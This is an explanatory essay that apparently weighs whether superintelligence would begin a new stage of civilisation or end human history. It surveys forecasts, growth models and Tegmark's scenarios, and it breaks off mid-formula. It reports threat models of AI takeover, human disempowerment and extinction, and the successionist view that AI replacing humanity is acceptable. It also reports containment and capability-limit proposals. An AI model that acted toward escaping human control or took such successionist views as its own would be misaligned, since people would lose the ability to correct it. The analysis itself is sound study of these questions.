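# Would superintelligence living alongside humans begin a new stage of civilisation or end human history?

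## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying to. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about what would happen to humanity if someone succeeded. Some expect a new stage of civilisation, comparable to those that began with farming and industry, in which people still take part. Others expect human history to end, by which they may mean that everyone dies, that people live on with no say in events, or that the world's order stops changing for good. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for these different predictions.

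### Superintelligence, and how near it is

The statistician I. J. Good proposed an influential early definition of superintelligence in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, an online collection of quotations. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out the condition that follows, which appears in the fuller text on the reading site Bookmate: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought that human survival depended on building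 one early.

The definition most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and covers any mind that far outperforms humans at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that "virtually all" excludes systems like chess programs, which beat every human at chess but are useless at nearly everything else. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* sets a stricter test, which requires that in every cognitive domain a system either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player cannot beat a careful human. A system with one or two weak areas, where it performed only at a human level, could meet Bostrom's definition but fail Yudkowsky's test.

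All of these definitions describe performance and leave open what the system aims at and how much power it holds. Popular definitions of the related term "singularity" are sometimes less careful. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, describes it as a turning point at which AI "transcends human control and comprehension". Anyone who starts from that definition has assumed that humans lose control before considering any arguments about it.

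In late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies, and many of the forecasters who follow them, expect something like superintelligence within a few years, though their predictions often concern different milestones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", Sanders reports. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence in two to three years. This means human-level ability across the board, which is short of superintelligence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AI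 that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. How far to trust these forecasts depends partly on how accurate past ones were. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts and professional forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress. Company heads had slightly overestimated it, and events they expected in six months took six to 18.

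### What counts as a stage

A stage of civilisation is a long period that begins with a lasting change in how a society produces goods, organises itself and makes decisions. The Industrial Revolution began such a stage. Machines took over much manual work, people moved to cities, and governments eventually became answerable to mass electorates. A faster computer would not begin a new stage if people went on working, living and governing themselves much as before.

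People who expect superintelligence tend to compare it to the Industrial Revolution. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Hassabis predicts ten times the impact at ten times the speed, or a century of change in ten years, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). These figures are rough, but clearly nobody in this group expects an ordinary new technology.

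Two other schemes divide time differently. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* sorts life by how much of itself it can redesign. According to expanding.mind's summary, *Life 3.0*, the first kind evolves both its hardware and its software (roughly, body and behaviour), the second can learn new software, and the third can redesign both. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that humanity is entering a "rite of passage" and may come through it to a civilisation's adulthood.

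These pictures differ on whether the new stage has to include humans. In Amodei's it does, because the stage is humanity growing up. In Tegmark's, a planet of machines that redesign themselves would be Life 3.0 even if no people were left on it. The industrial comparison covers only the size of the change, and an enormous change could make people richer and freer or leave them out of the new stage.

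"Coexistence" is also a loose term. It means that humans and a superintelligence both exist over a long period, whoever holds power, and people use it for at least three arrangements. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want humans to stay in charge, with limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The physicist Will Marshall wants people to start imagining a world in which neither side controls the other, according to Fišić (2026), in *Ljudska rasa nije spremna za dolazak superinteligencije*. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. All three count as coexistence, but someone who strongly supports one might strongly oppose another.

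### Three ways for human history to end

The plainest meaning of "end human history" is extinction. A former Anthropic researcher told CBS News in September 2026 that out-of-control AI development could kill everyone (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

History could also end for humans while every human stayed alive, if they lost their collective power to decide where their civilisation goes, called "human authorship" here. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that the most likely future is one in which people survive but are permanently ruled by a hopefully kind machine. Humans could lose authorship by deliberately handing final decisions to AI, or gradually, as governments and firms found that they no longer needed human work or consent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari means this kind of ending when he distinguishes the end of history from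 the end of its human-dominated part. AI companies were also quarrelling about it in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei had to deny wanting humanity to give up its free will to AI and called the idea "absurd", as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) reports.

The remaining sense is lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the main features of the world's order for a very long time. A small ruling group might, for example, use AI police and AI soldiers to keep its own laws in force for ten thousand years. Humans would still be giving the orders, which is a good reason to distinguish lock-in from AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the two as separate challenges. Voters could also bring about lock-in by using their authorship to approve a constitution that an AI enforces and no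 one can amend, which would leave their grandchildren very little authorship of their own.

(None of this is quite what the philosophers Alexandre Kojève and Francis Fukuyama meant by the end of history, which was roughly the end of serious dispute over the best political order.)

The three endings overlap but are distinct. Extinction ends human authorship, but it doesn't have to bring lock-in, because the machines left behind might keep changing the world. Authorship can also end without lock-in if AI rulers rebuild society every few years and never consult humans. A full lock-in takes the biggest decisions away from later generations, though it may leave them many small ones.

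They can also come at different times. Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse when they argue about how long is left. One is the "Point of No Return", after which "human decisions can no longer change how things play out". Others are the date of a visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge, and the date when everybody is dead. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the point of no return during 2027. People living just after that point might notice nothing, because they would still be going to work and holding elections. A historian would have trouble dating the end of human history.

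### The argument for a new stage

Writers who expect a new stage seldom set their reasoning out in steps. Put that way, it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence arrives.
2. Humans survive beside it over a long period.
3. They keep enough of what makes history theirs.
4. The transition causes no irreversible loss.
5. So a new stage of civilisation begins, and humans take part in it.

The "transition" in premise 4 is the time between AI that matches skilled humans and a settled order that includes superintelligence. Premises 2 to 4 each rule out one of the endings above. Premise 2 rules out extinction, and premise 3 rules out the end of authorship, at least for anyone who thinks authorship is what makes history human. Premise 4 rules out lock-in and other irreparable damage, such as a war during the transition that killed most people.

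The argument needs a further premise, that a superintelligence would change how society produces, organises itself and decides. If people used a superintelligence only to answer hard questions in mathematics, all four stated premises could be true and the old stage would continue. Most people on either side would readily add the missing premise, since they expect the change to be far larger than industrialisation. The prediction of a *new stage* rests on premise 1 and this addition. Premises 2, 3 and 4 support only the second half of the conclusion, that *humans take part*.

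Premise 2 is also peculiar because the question usually assumes it. Asking what would follow if a superintelligence were *coexisting* with humans rules out extinction, so part of the conclusion is true before anyone has argued for it. This can make a grim forecast sound cheerful. Suppose someone gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and gives the survivors, if there are any, a 90% chance of keeping their authorship and avoiding irreversible loss. Asked about coexistence, this person can honestly answer that a new stage with humans in it is 90% likely. Asked about superintelligence without assuming survival, the same person has to multiply the two figures and answer 18%.

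The stipulation that a superintelligence lives alongside humans also doesn't guarantee that the coexistence will last. The two might live side by side for five years, or fifty, after human extinction has become unavoidable. To the people living through them, the early years could look much like the start of a lasting coexistence, so their survival so far would be weak evidence about which outcome to expect.

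The question's two answers, a new stage of civilisation and the end of human history, do not exclude each other. How a society makes decisions is part of what defines a stage, and replacing human decision-makers with artificial ones would be one of the deepest such changes anyone can describe. The future that Teslo's acquaintance expects is therefore a new stage, and it is also the end of human history in the sense that people no longer decide its course. If anything, it is a clearer case of a new stage than the future OpenAI says it wants, in which people go on making the final decisions as they do now. Two people could agree on everything that happens in the future the acquaintance expects and still disagree about which answer describes it.

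This is why it helps to ask which premise a person rejects before asking whether they are hopeful. Those who would welcome the rule of a trusted superintelligence and those who dread it may both reject premise 3, and disagree only about whether the loss matters. Some of the hopeful would instead accept premise 3, because they think good lives are enough to keep history human. Successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, can reject premise 2 and still look forward to a new stage. Others do not accept premise 1. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) treats the inevitability of superintelligence as a story that technology leaders tell, in which only they can keep everyone safe. On this view, people could still choose not to make premise 1 true.

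| Position | 1. It arrives | 2. Humans survive | 3. History stays theirs | 4. No irreversible loss | A new stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control (OpenAI) | Accepts, with limits on capability | Accepts | Accepts, if people stay in control | Accepts, if the limits work | Yes |
| A trusted superintelligence rules (the lab employee in Teslo) | Accepts | Accepts, hopefully | Denies, or says good lives are enough | Denies, since the change is permanent | Yes, under AI rule |
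| Neither side controls the other (Marshall, in Fišić) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts in part, since power is shared | Depends on the terms | Yes |
| No humans remain (the former researcher on CBS News) | Accepts | Denies | Does not arise | Denies | Not for humans |
| Successionism | Accepts | Says it is not required | Says it is not required | Says human extinction need not count as one | Yes, for AI |
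| Humans survive but their history stops (Harari) | Accepts | Accepts | Denies | Usually denies | Yes, but not a human one |
| Lock-in | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts at most for a while | Denies | Yes, and perhaps the last |
| Superintelligence is not inevitable (O'Sullivan) | Doubts | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Not from this cause |

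## The case that a new stage would begin

People who expect superintelligence to open a new stage of civilisation usually argue from history. Farming and industry each changed how people produced things, lived together and governed themselves, and hardly anyone foresaw either. A machine that outthinks people seems capable of doing the same. Four accounts make this idea more precise. The economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to two million years of economic output. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed the moments when life reorganised itself. Max Tegmark divided life into three kinds, and the scientist James Lovelock argued that intelligent machines would need a living planet. Together they make a good case that something new could begin, but the record is much less encouraging about whether humans would have a part in it.

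### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, treats world output since two million BC as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. "Steady" means exponential, so that output takes the same time to double throughout a period. In the simpler of his two models, total output is a sum of such terms:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + …

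Here Y is world output at time t, each D is the doubling time of one mode of growth, and each c sets how large that mode was at the start. A fast mode can begin as a negligible share of output and grow unnoticed for a long time. Eventually it overtakes the slower mode, and the whole economy then grows at the faster mode's pace.

Simply adding the old and new economies together assumes that neither affects the other. Hanson prefers a version in which they interact, combining two growth modes x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The higher the value of a, the more abrupt the transition between them. The best fit for the transition to farming is a = 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it is 0.094, a transition so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it when Hanson wrote.

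| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Start of dominance, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains (for comparison) | 34 million years | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

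To predict the next growth mode, Hanson assumes that future jumps will resemble past ones. In the preferred model, the hunting economy doubled about 155 times as fast as brain size had, farming about 245 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, and dividing that by each speed-up gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimates the date by comparing how much the economy grew under each mode. Industry has already multiplied output by more than hunting or farming did, so on that measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the next mode will arrive in 2072.

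The close agreement of those three doubling times is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the three speed-ups compares the size of animal brains with the size of an economy, and Hanson concedes that these aren't directly comparable. Without it, only two speed-ups are left. If we treat them as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the usual 95% range for a third runs from no speed-up to about 39,000 times, which would put the next doubling time between seven years and an hour and a half. Including the brain comparison narrows the range to between 48 and 650 times, or a doubling time of roughly half a week to seven weeks, so nearly all the precision comes from the comparison that is hardest to defend.

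The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of model. The plain sum fits the 54 data points almost as well as the preferred model (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%), but its past jumps imply a next doubling time of between under three weeks and four years. It also needs the unnamed 58-year mode, which seems to be there only to smooth the curve. The data on the hunting era are also thin. For everything before 10,000 BC, Hanson relies on two population estimates that draw on genetic evidence.

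Hanson tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold, while the plain sum forecast 35-fold growth and the preferred model 22-fold. But industry was well under way by 1900, so this tests whether a model can follow a transition that has already begun, which is easier than foreseeing one.

More than two decades have now passed, which allows a further test. On the preferred model's fitted figures, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled, according to data in the economist David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Growth has not yet reached industry's "true" doubling time of 6.3 years, which is the starting point for the forecast of a few weeks.

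In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within a century. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) covers the same three eras but projects a much slower "fourth age", in which the economy doubles over years.

Roodman's paper raises a more basic doubt, about whether the past contains separate modes at all. Roodman models output with a single rule, in which the growth rate rises smoothly as the economy gets bigger:

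growth rate = s·Y^B

The best estimate of B is 0.55, which means that, leaving aside random shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling therefore takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so output in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047. On this curve the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations".

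Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman reads the result as a sign of instability. Growth might rise a great deal, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse if it destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same rule to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s. A more ordinary forecast for the economy, based on slowing population growth and two centuries of steady growth in output per person in rich countries, is growth of 2.5% a year or less. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) warns against high confidence in predictions that stretch growth models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

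I find the economic reasoning Hanson later added stronger than the curve-fitting, because it would hold even if every number before 1800 were wrong. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he points out that most inventions improve one sector, and any one sector is a small part of the economy.

 Human labour is different. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes on wages, so a machine that could replace or greatly improve labour would affect everything at once. Factories could also turn out such workers far faster than people can raise and train children, and the workers would get cheaper as computers did. This argument doesn't need superintelligence. Machines that did most mental work about as well as people would be enough. (Hanson's arithmetic in the article is a little off. He expects a 60- to 250-fold speed-up from a 15-year doubling time and gives the result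 as a week to a month, when it should be three weeks to three months.)

### Major evolutionary transitions

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry studied how living things are organised, which growth rates don't measure. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, their 1995 theory defined a major transition mainly as a change in how "information is stored and transmitted". Their second criterion was that things which could once reproduce independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The complex cell, which probably formed when one microbe took in another, meets both criteria. Human society with language was the eighth and last transition on their list, but critics have objected that it fails the second criterion because people did not fuse into a larger individual.

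AI does well on the first criterion. People pass on what they learn slowly, through speech and writing, and much of it is lost when they die. A trained AI system can pass all its skills to a million copies in the time it takes to copy a file. If language was a big enough change to make the list, there is a good case for including minds that can be copied.

Humans with AI fail the second criterion, at least for now. People can still have children without help from AI, and AI systems still depend on people for their chips and electricity. The biologist Paul Rainey thinks this could change. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argues that outside conditions can force separate organisms to evolve as a unit before they have any tendency to do so themselves.

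His example is an experiment in which two strains of bacteria grew together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used each to start two new ones. In a comparison group they picked the survivors at random. After 35 rounds the faster-growing strain had taken over every community in the comparison group, while selection had kept the other communities mixed. Rainey expects that with more rounds the strains would evolve ways of keeping the balance themselves, and the experimenters could stop choosing.

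For humans, the equivalent would be a law or custom that gives every child an AI device loaded with what the parents' devices have learned. Families whose devices helped them have and raise more children would spread, along with their devices. Over time, people would become more dependent on the devices, until the two reproduced as a single unit. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable" and worries that governments or religious groups could tamper with what gets passed on.

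The setup may be imminent, but the evolution would be slow. Thirty-five human generations take about nine centuries, whereas the forecasters in the previous section expect superintelligence within years. Rainey's AI partner is a personal device that stays with one family and is far from being a superintelligence. A human and an AI could also come to reproduce as one without thinking as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) describes five levels of integration, from using a tool to sharing one lasting set of memories and meanings that both partners can revise. Shi regards the lower levels as common or emerging and the top one as "not established".

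Even a successful transition might not preserve human authorship of history. The bacteria that became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, are now enormously numerous, but they have lost nearly all their genes (human mitochondria keep 37) and can't live outside the cell. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms coexist with the more complex ones after a transition rather than disappearing. Free-living bacteria, which stayed out, are still everywhere, but they don't control what animals do.

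### Tegmark's stages and aftermaths

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) has the simplest scheme. Bacteria are Life 1.0, and humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn languages and trades that aren't in their genes. Tegmark estimates that the connections in a brain hold around 100 terabytes of information, against about one gigabyte in human DNA, so most of what an adult knows can't have been inherited. Life 3.0 would also design its own body. People with pacemakers or artificial knees have begun to do this, and Tegmark suggests calling them Life 2.1.

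By this standard, a superintelligence that could redesign its own hardware would begin a new stage almost by definition, whether or not that stage included people. Bacteria survived the arrival of Life 2.0, but humans are the only example of Life 2.0 so far.

Tegmark is quite open about this, and the book goes on to describe twelve possible aftermaths.

| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Do humans remain? | Who has the last word? |
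|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | Owners of property, most of it held by machines |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | The AI, openly |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | The AI, from hiding |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans, except that the AI blocks any rival superintelligence |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The humans who confine the AI |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some, unhappily | The AI |
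| Descendants | Yes | No, they die out gently | The AI |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | The AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans, some of them part machine or uploaded |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans, without advanced technology |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

Superintelligence exists in eight of these futures, and humans remain in six of the eight. Humans clearly have final control only in the "enslaved god" scenario, though they keep most of it under the gatekeeper. In that scenario, people would still direct their own history, but their future would be partly locked in because the gatekeeper permanently holds back technology.

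These counts are not probabilities. Tegmark chose the scenarios to get readers to think about which future they want, and adding more scenarios in which humans die out would have changed the proportions but not the odds. The list does show that many different worlds fit the phrase "a new stage in which humans still exist", including one in which humans are kept in a zoo.

### Lovelock's living planet

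Lovelock is the only one of the four who argues that machines would have their own reason to keep other life around. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things and their surroundings together regulate the Earth and keep it habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted an age of electronic beings that would design themselves and think perhaps 10,000 times faster than people.

Lovelock's argument for coexistence starts with the Sun, which is slowly getting brighter. Living things have kept the Earth cool in spite of this, largely by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. He thought that on a planet with oceans, around 50°C would be ruinous for machines as well as for organisms. Electronic beings living here would therefore want to keep alive the organisms that cool the planet. He expected them to regard humans roughly as humans regard plants.

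The argument is weak in several places. A superintelligence could cool the planet in other ways, such as with mirrors in orbit. It could also leave Earth, since the Moon and the asteroids have no rain or oxygen to corrode metal, and night and clouds don't interrupt sunlight in space. The danger is also remote, because the Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years. That time would seem even longer to a being that thinks 10,000 times faster than we do.

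Machines on Earth might have a much more urgent heat problem, and forests would do little to solve it. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use would match the sunlight in fewer than 13 doublings. If energy use kept pace with an economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks, as in Hanson's forecast, that would take about seven months, and the waste heat would cook the planet. The machines would need to limit their growth or move it into space. Covering the land with solar panels and radiators might suit them better than keeping forests.

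Even if every step of Lovelock's argument held, it would give machines a reason to protect plankton, soil microbes and forests, but not people, whose main effect on the climate at present is to warm it. So it offers some support for the survival of organic life, little for the survival of humans, and none for human authorship of history. Machines might keep humans for reasons unrelated to the climate, such as trade or a bargain between the two sides.

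### Who ran the earlier stages

It is reasonable to argue from the past that a new stage could begin. The more hopeful argument is that humans came through the shifts to farming and industry and ran both of the resulting societies, so they should come through the arrival of superintelligence as well.

But humans ran farming and industrial societies because nothing else could. An ox could pull a plough and a steam engine could drive a loom, but neither could keep the accounts or command an army. Their staying in charge then is very weak evidence that humans would stay in charge alongside something that did these jobs better.

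Hanson's own series includes a transition in which a competitor did appear, when humans arrived among the other animals, and the incumbents lost. Anyone who counts that transition when estimating the speed of the next mode should also count it when considering who will run it. Hanson draws this conclusion himself. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says that foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers. He expects more capable AIs to run the world in their turn, and advises people to "join the new world as best they can". He thinks of these AIs as humanity's descendants and is not much troubled.

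The history looks worse for particular groups than for humanity as a whole. Humanity survived the arrival of farming, but a great many hunting peoples did not, and most people today descend from farmers. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the closest precedent for a bad outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. His milder example is the samurai, who were among the most skilled swordsmen in the world when conscripted peasants with rifles made them obsolete. Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which the danger comes from the people who control AI.

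Wealth has not been a reliable protection either. In his magazine article, Hanson assumes that humans who lost their wages could live comfortably on land and shares, whose value would rise sharply. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that capital mostly meant farmland before the industrial revolution. Industrialisation changed what counted as capital, and those who had owned the old kind gradually lost control.

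The same history also has a more hopeful pattern. In the blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argues that with each new mode, the first adopters have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours could copy the new methods and trade with it. Latecomers should do better still as information spreads more easily and economies depend more on each other.

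That pattern depends on latecomers being able to adopt the new way of life. A farmer's daughter could take a job in a mill, and a country without railways could build some. One reader replied under Hanson's post that people who lost work to industry could move to other parts of the economy, whereas AI could take over most of the economy. Carvalho similarly argues that people moved up to mental tasks when machines took over physical ones, and that this time there may be no higher kind of work to move to. People can't join superintelligence the way they joined industry. They would have to merge with the machines, own them or control them, and the history of farming and industry has no example of humans doing any of these with something more intelligent than themselves.

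### The objection to talk of epochs

Some critics distrust such predictions. O'Sullivan regards the inevitability of superintelligence as a story told by technology leaders and calls it "a quasi-political forecast" in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. He notes that the people who warn most loudly about these systems are often building them. Once the public accepts that the next epoch is coming, it stops asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, and a small group of technologists decides the future by default.

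In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She argues that a machine with no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence does not become more than human by solving problems faster. In her view, calling it superhuman reduces our idea of a person to the things machines are good at, which makes it easier to hand over human decisions. Vallor thinks AI enthusiasts and doomsayers both do this.

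One reply to O'Sullivan is that a forecast can serve someone's interests and still be right. The idea also did not begin with companies that had AI to sell. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Hanson was an academic economist when he fitted his curves in the 1990s. Company heads have a motive to exaggerate, but Todd found that most experts and professional forecasters, who have less reason to, recently expected too little.

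The case for a new stage depends on what machines can do. If they did most of the world's mental work, production and government would change enormously, even if the machines felt nothing. Vallor may well be right that such machines would not deserve the word "superhuman", and their lack of feeling would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to welcome them as successors.

The complaint about inevitability is harder to answer. Hanson's and Roodman's equations both model output over time, with no term for human decisions. That may be reasonable for farming, which spread over thousands of years without anyone choosing it for the whole species. Superintelligence, however, is something a small number of companies are deliberately trying to build. These companies need enormous data centres and governments can regulate them, but equations fitted to past growth can't predict whether governments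 will do so.

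## Coexistence with humans in control

Growth curves can't show who would run a new stage of civilisation, because that depends partly on what people choose to build. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the head of Microsoft AI, an OpenAI executive, OpenAI's two leaders and the British prime minister, who are among the people with the most influence over that choice, each argued that humans must, and still can, keep the final say over very capable AI. They rely on different methods: containing the machines, preserving human-run institutions, limiting how capable AI becomes, and getting governments to agree.

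### Containment

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, starts from a problem he thinks nobody has solved: how to contain a self-improving superintelligence (secure and control it) and align it (make it "care" enough about humans not to harm them). People would have to keep doing both as the system changed, and every company, government and hobbyist would have to manage it. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer.

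He therefore proposes building something else. "Humanist superintelligence" would consist of systems that mostly work on one kind of problem each, with firm limits on how much they do on their own. Suleyman expects such systems to be easier to contain and align, and thinks they would still provide almost all the benefits of AI. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses difficult published medical cases. He reports that it got 85% of them right, while human doctors reached about 20% at best. (The doctors in that comparison were not allowed to consult references or colleagues.)

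A machine that only diagnosed diseases would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, just as a chess program is not. Suleyman's plan keeps humans in control largely by not building a general superintelligence. That is a reasonable way to avoid losing control, but it gives no reason to think people could control one if someone else built it.

It is also unclear how narrow these systems would be. The first use Suleyman describes is a companion that would help its owner learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers most of a person's life. MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates other AI models, and the models it coordinated were general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's o3. If a specialised product runs on general-purpose models, keeping it under control depends mostly on the limits on its autonomy. Those limits may put it at a disadvantage, since Suleyman concedes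 that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He says that solving this would take coordination between companies and governments.

### Human institutions

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, is more concerned with who runs companies and governments. He gave a lecture on the subject at Harvard in October 2026. OpenAI published it the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in which he notes that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

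Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks most of the AI industry believes that AI will surpass human intelligence and take over more and more of the running of society, a belief he calls the "silent consensus". In his account, people in the industry think this is inevitable, but not necessarily good. Ball rejects both the outcome and its inevitability, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities while they go on running their institutions, and complains that the industry has no "positive vision for our institutional future".

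Ball's evidence is that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the consensus would have expected. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and a much greater loss of human power.

This is a guess about what people would have said, which is weaker evidence than a score of their actual predictions. But it fits with Todd's finding that AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Jobs have disappeared more slowly than AI's capabilities would suggest. Perhaps human institutions are hard to replace, because customers want someone to hold responsible and much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. Or perhaps firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the losses are still to come. We would expect high employment today under either explanation, so we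 can't yet tell from employment figures which is right.

Employment is also a poor measure of control. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, points out that software developers are free to refuse AI coding tools, but those who do will lose out to colleagues who use them, and then lose their jobs. A developer who gives in still counts as employed. O'Shei exaggerates in concluding that we already live in the world Altman warns against, since voters and managers can still change the rules developers work under. But people could keep their jobs for a long time while having less and less say in how they do them.

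Ball is unusually clear about what would prove him wrong. If autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, he told the Harvard audience, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". This is a good test. Ordinary people have power in a liberal society partly because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. Companies with no staff don't need anyone's work, and if they charged less, customers could shift much of the economy to them without anyone voting for the change. But the result might come too late, because by the time such companies were clearly winning, they might control much of the wealth and infrastructure that a government would need to rein them in.

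### Limits on capability

Twelve days after Ball's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a statement for OpenAI. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and give this as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes the first of their two principles as "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

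Altman and Brockman argue for limiting superintelligence because, even if it were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Alignment concerns what a system aims at, whereas control means that people can correct it. Suppose a well-meaning superintelligence gives a parliament a new tax code of 40,000 interlocking rules and promises that it will end poverty. The members could vote it down, but they would have no way to judge it. After a few such codes had worked, voting would become a formality. Altman and Brockman want to keep AI close enough to human understanding that such votes remain meaningful.

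A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI backs one called perplexity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It describes how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln p(wᵢ))

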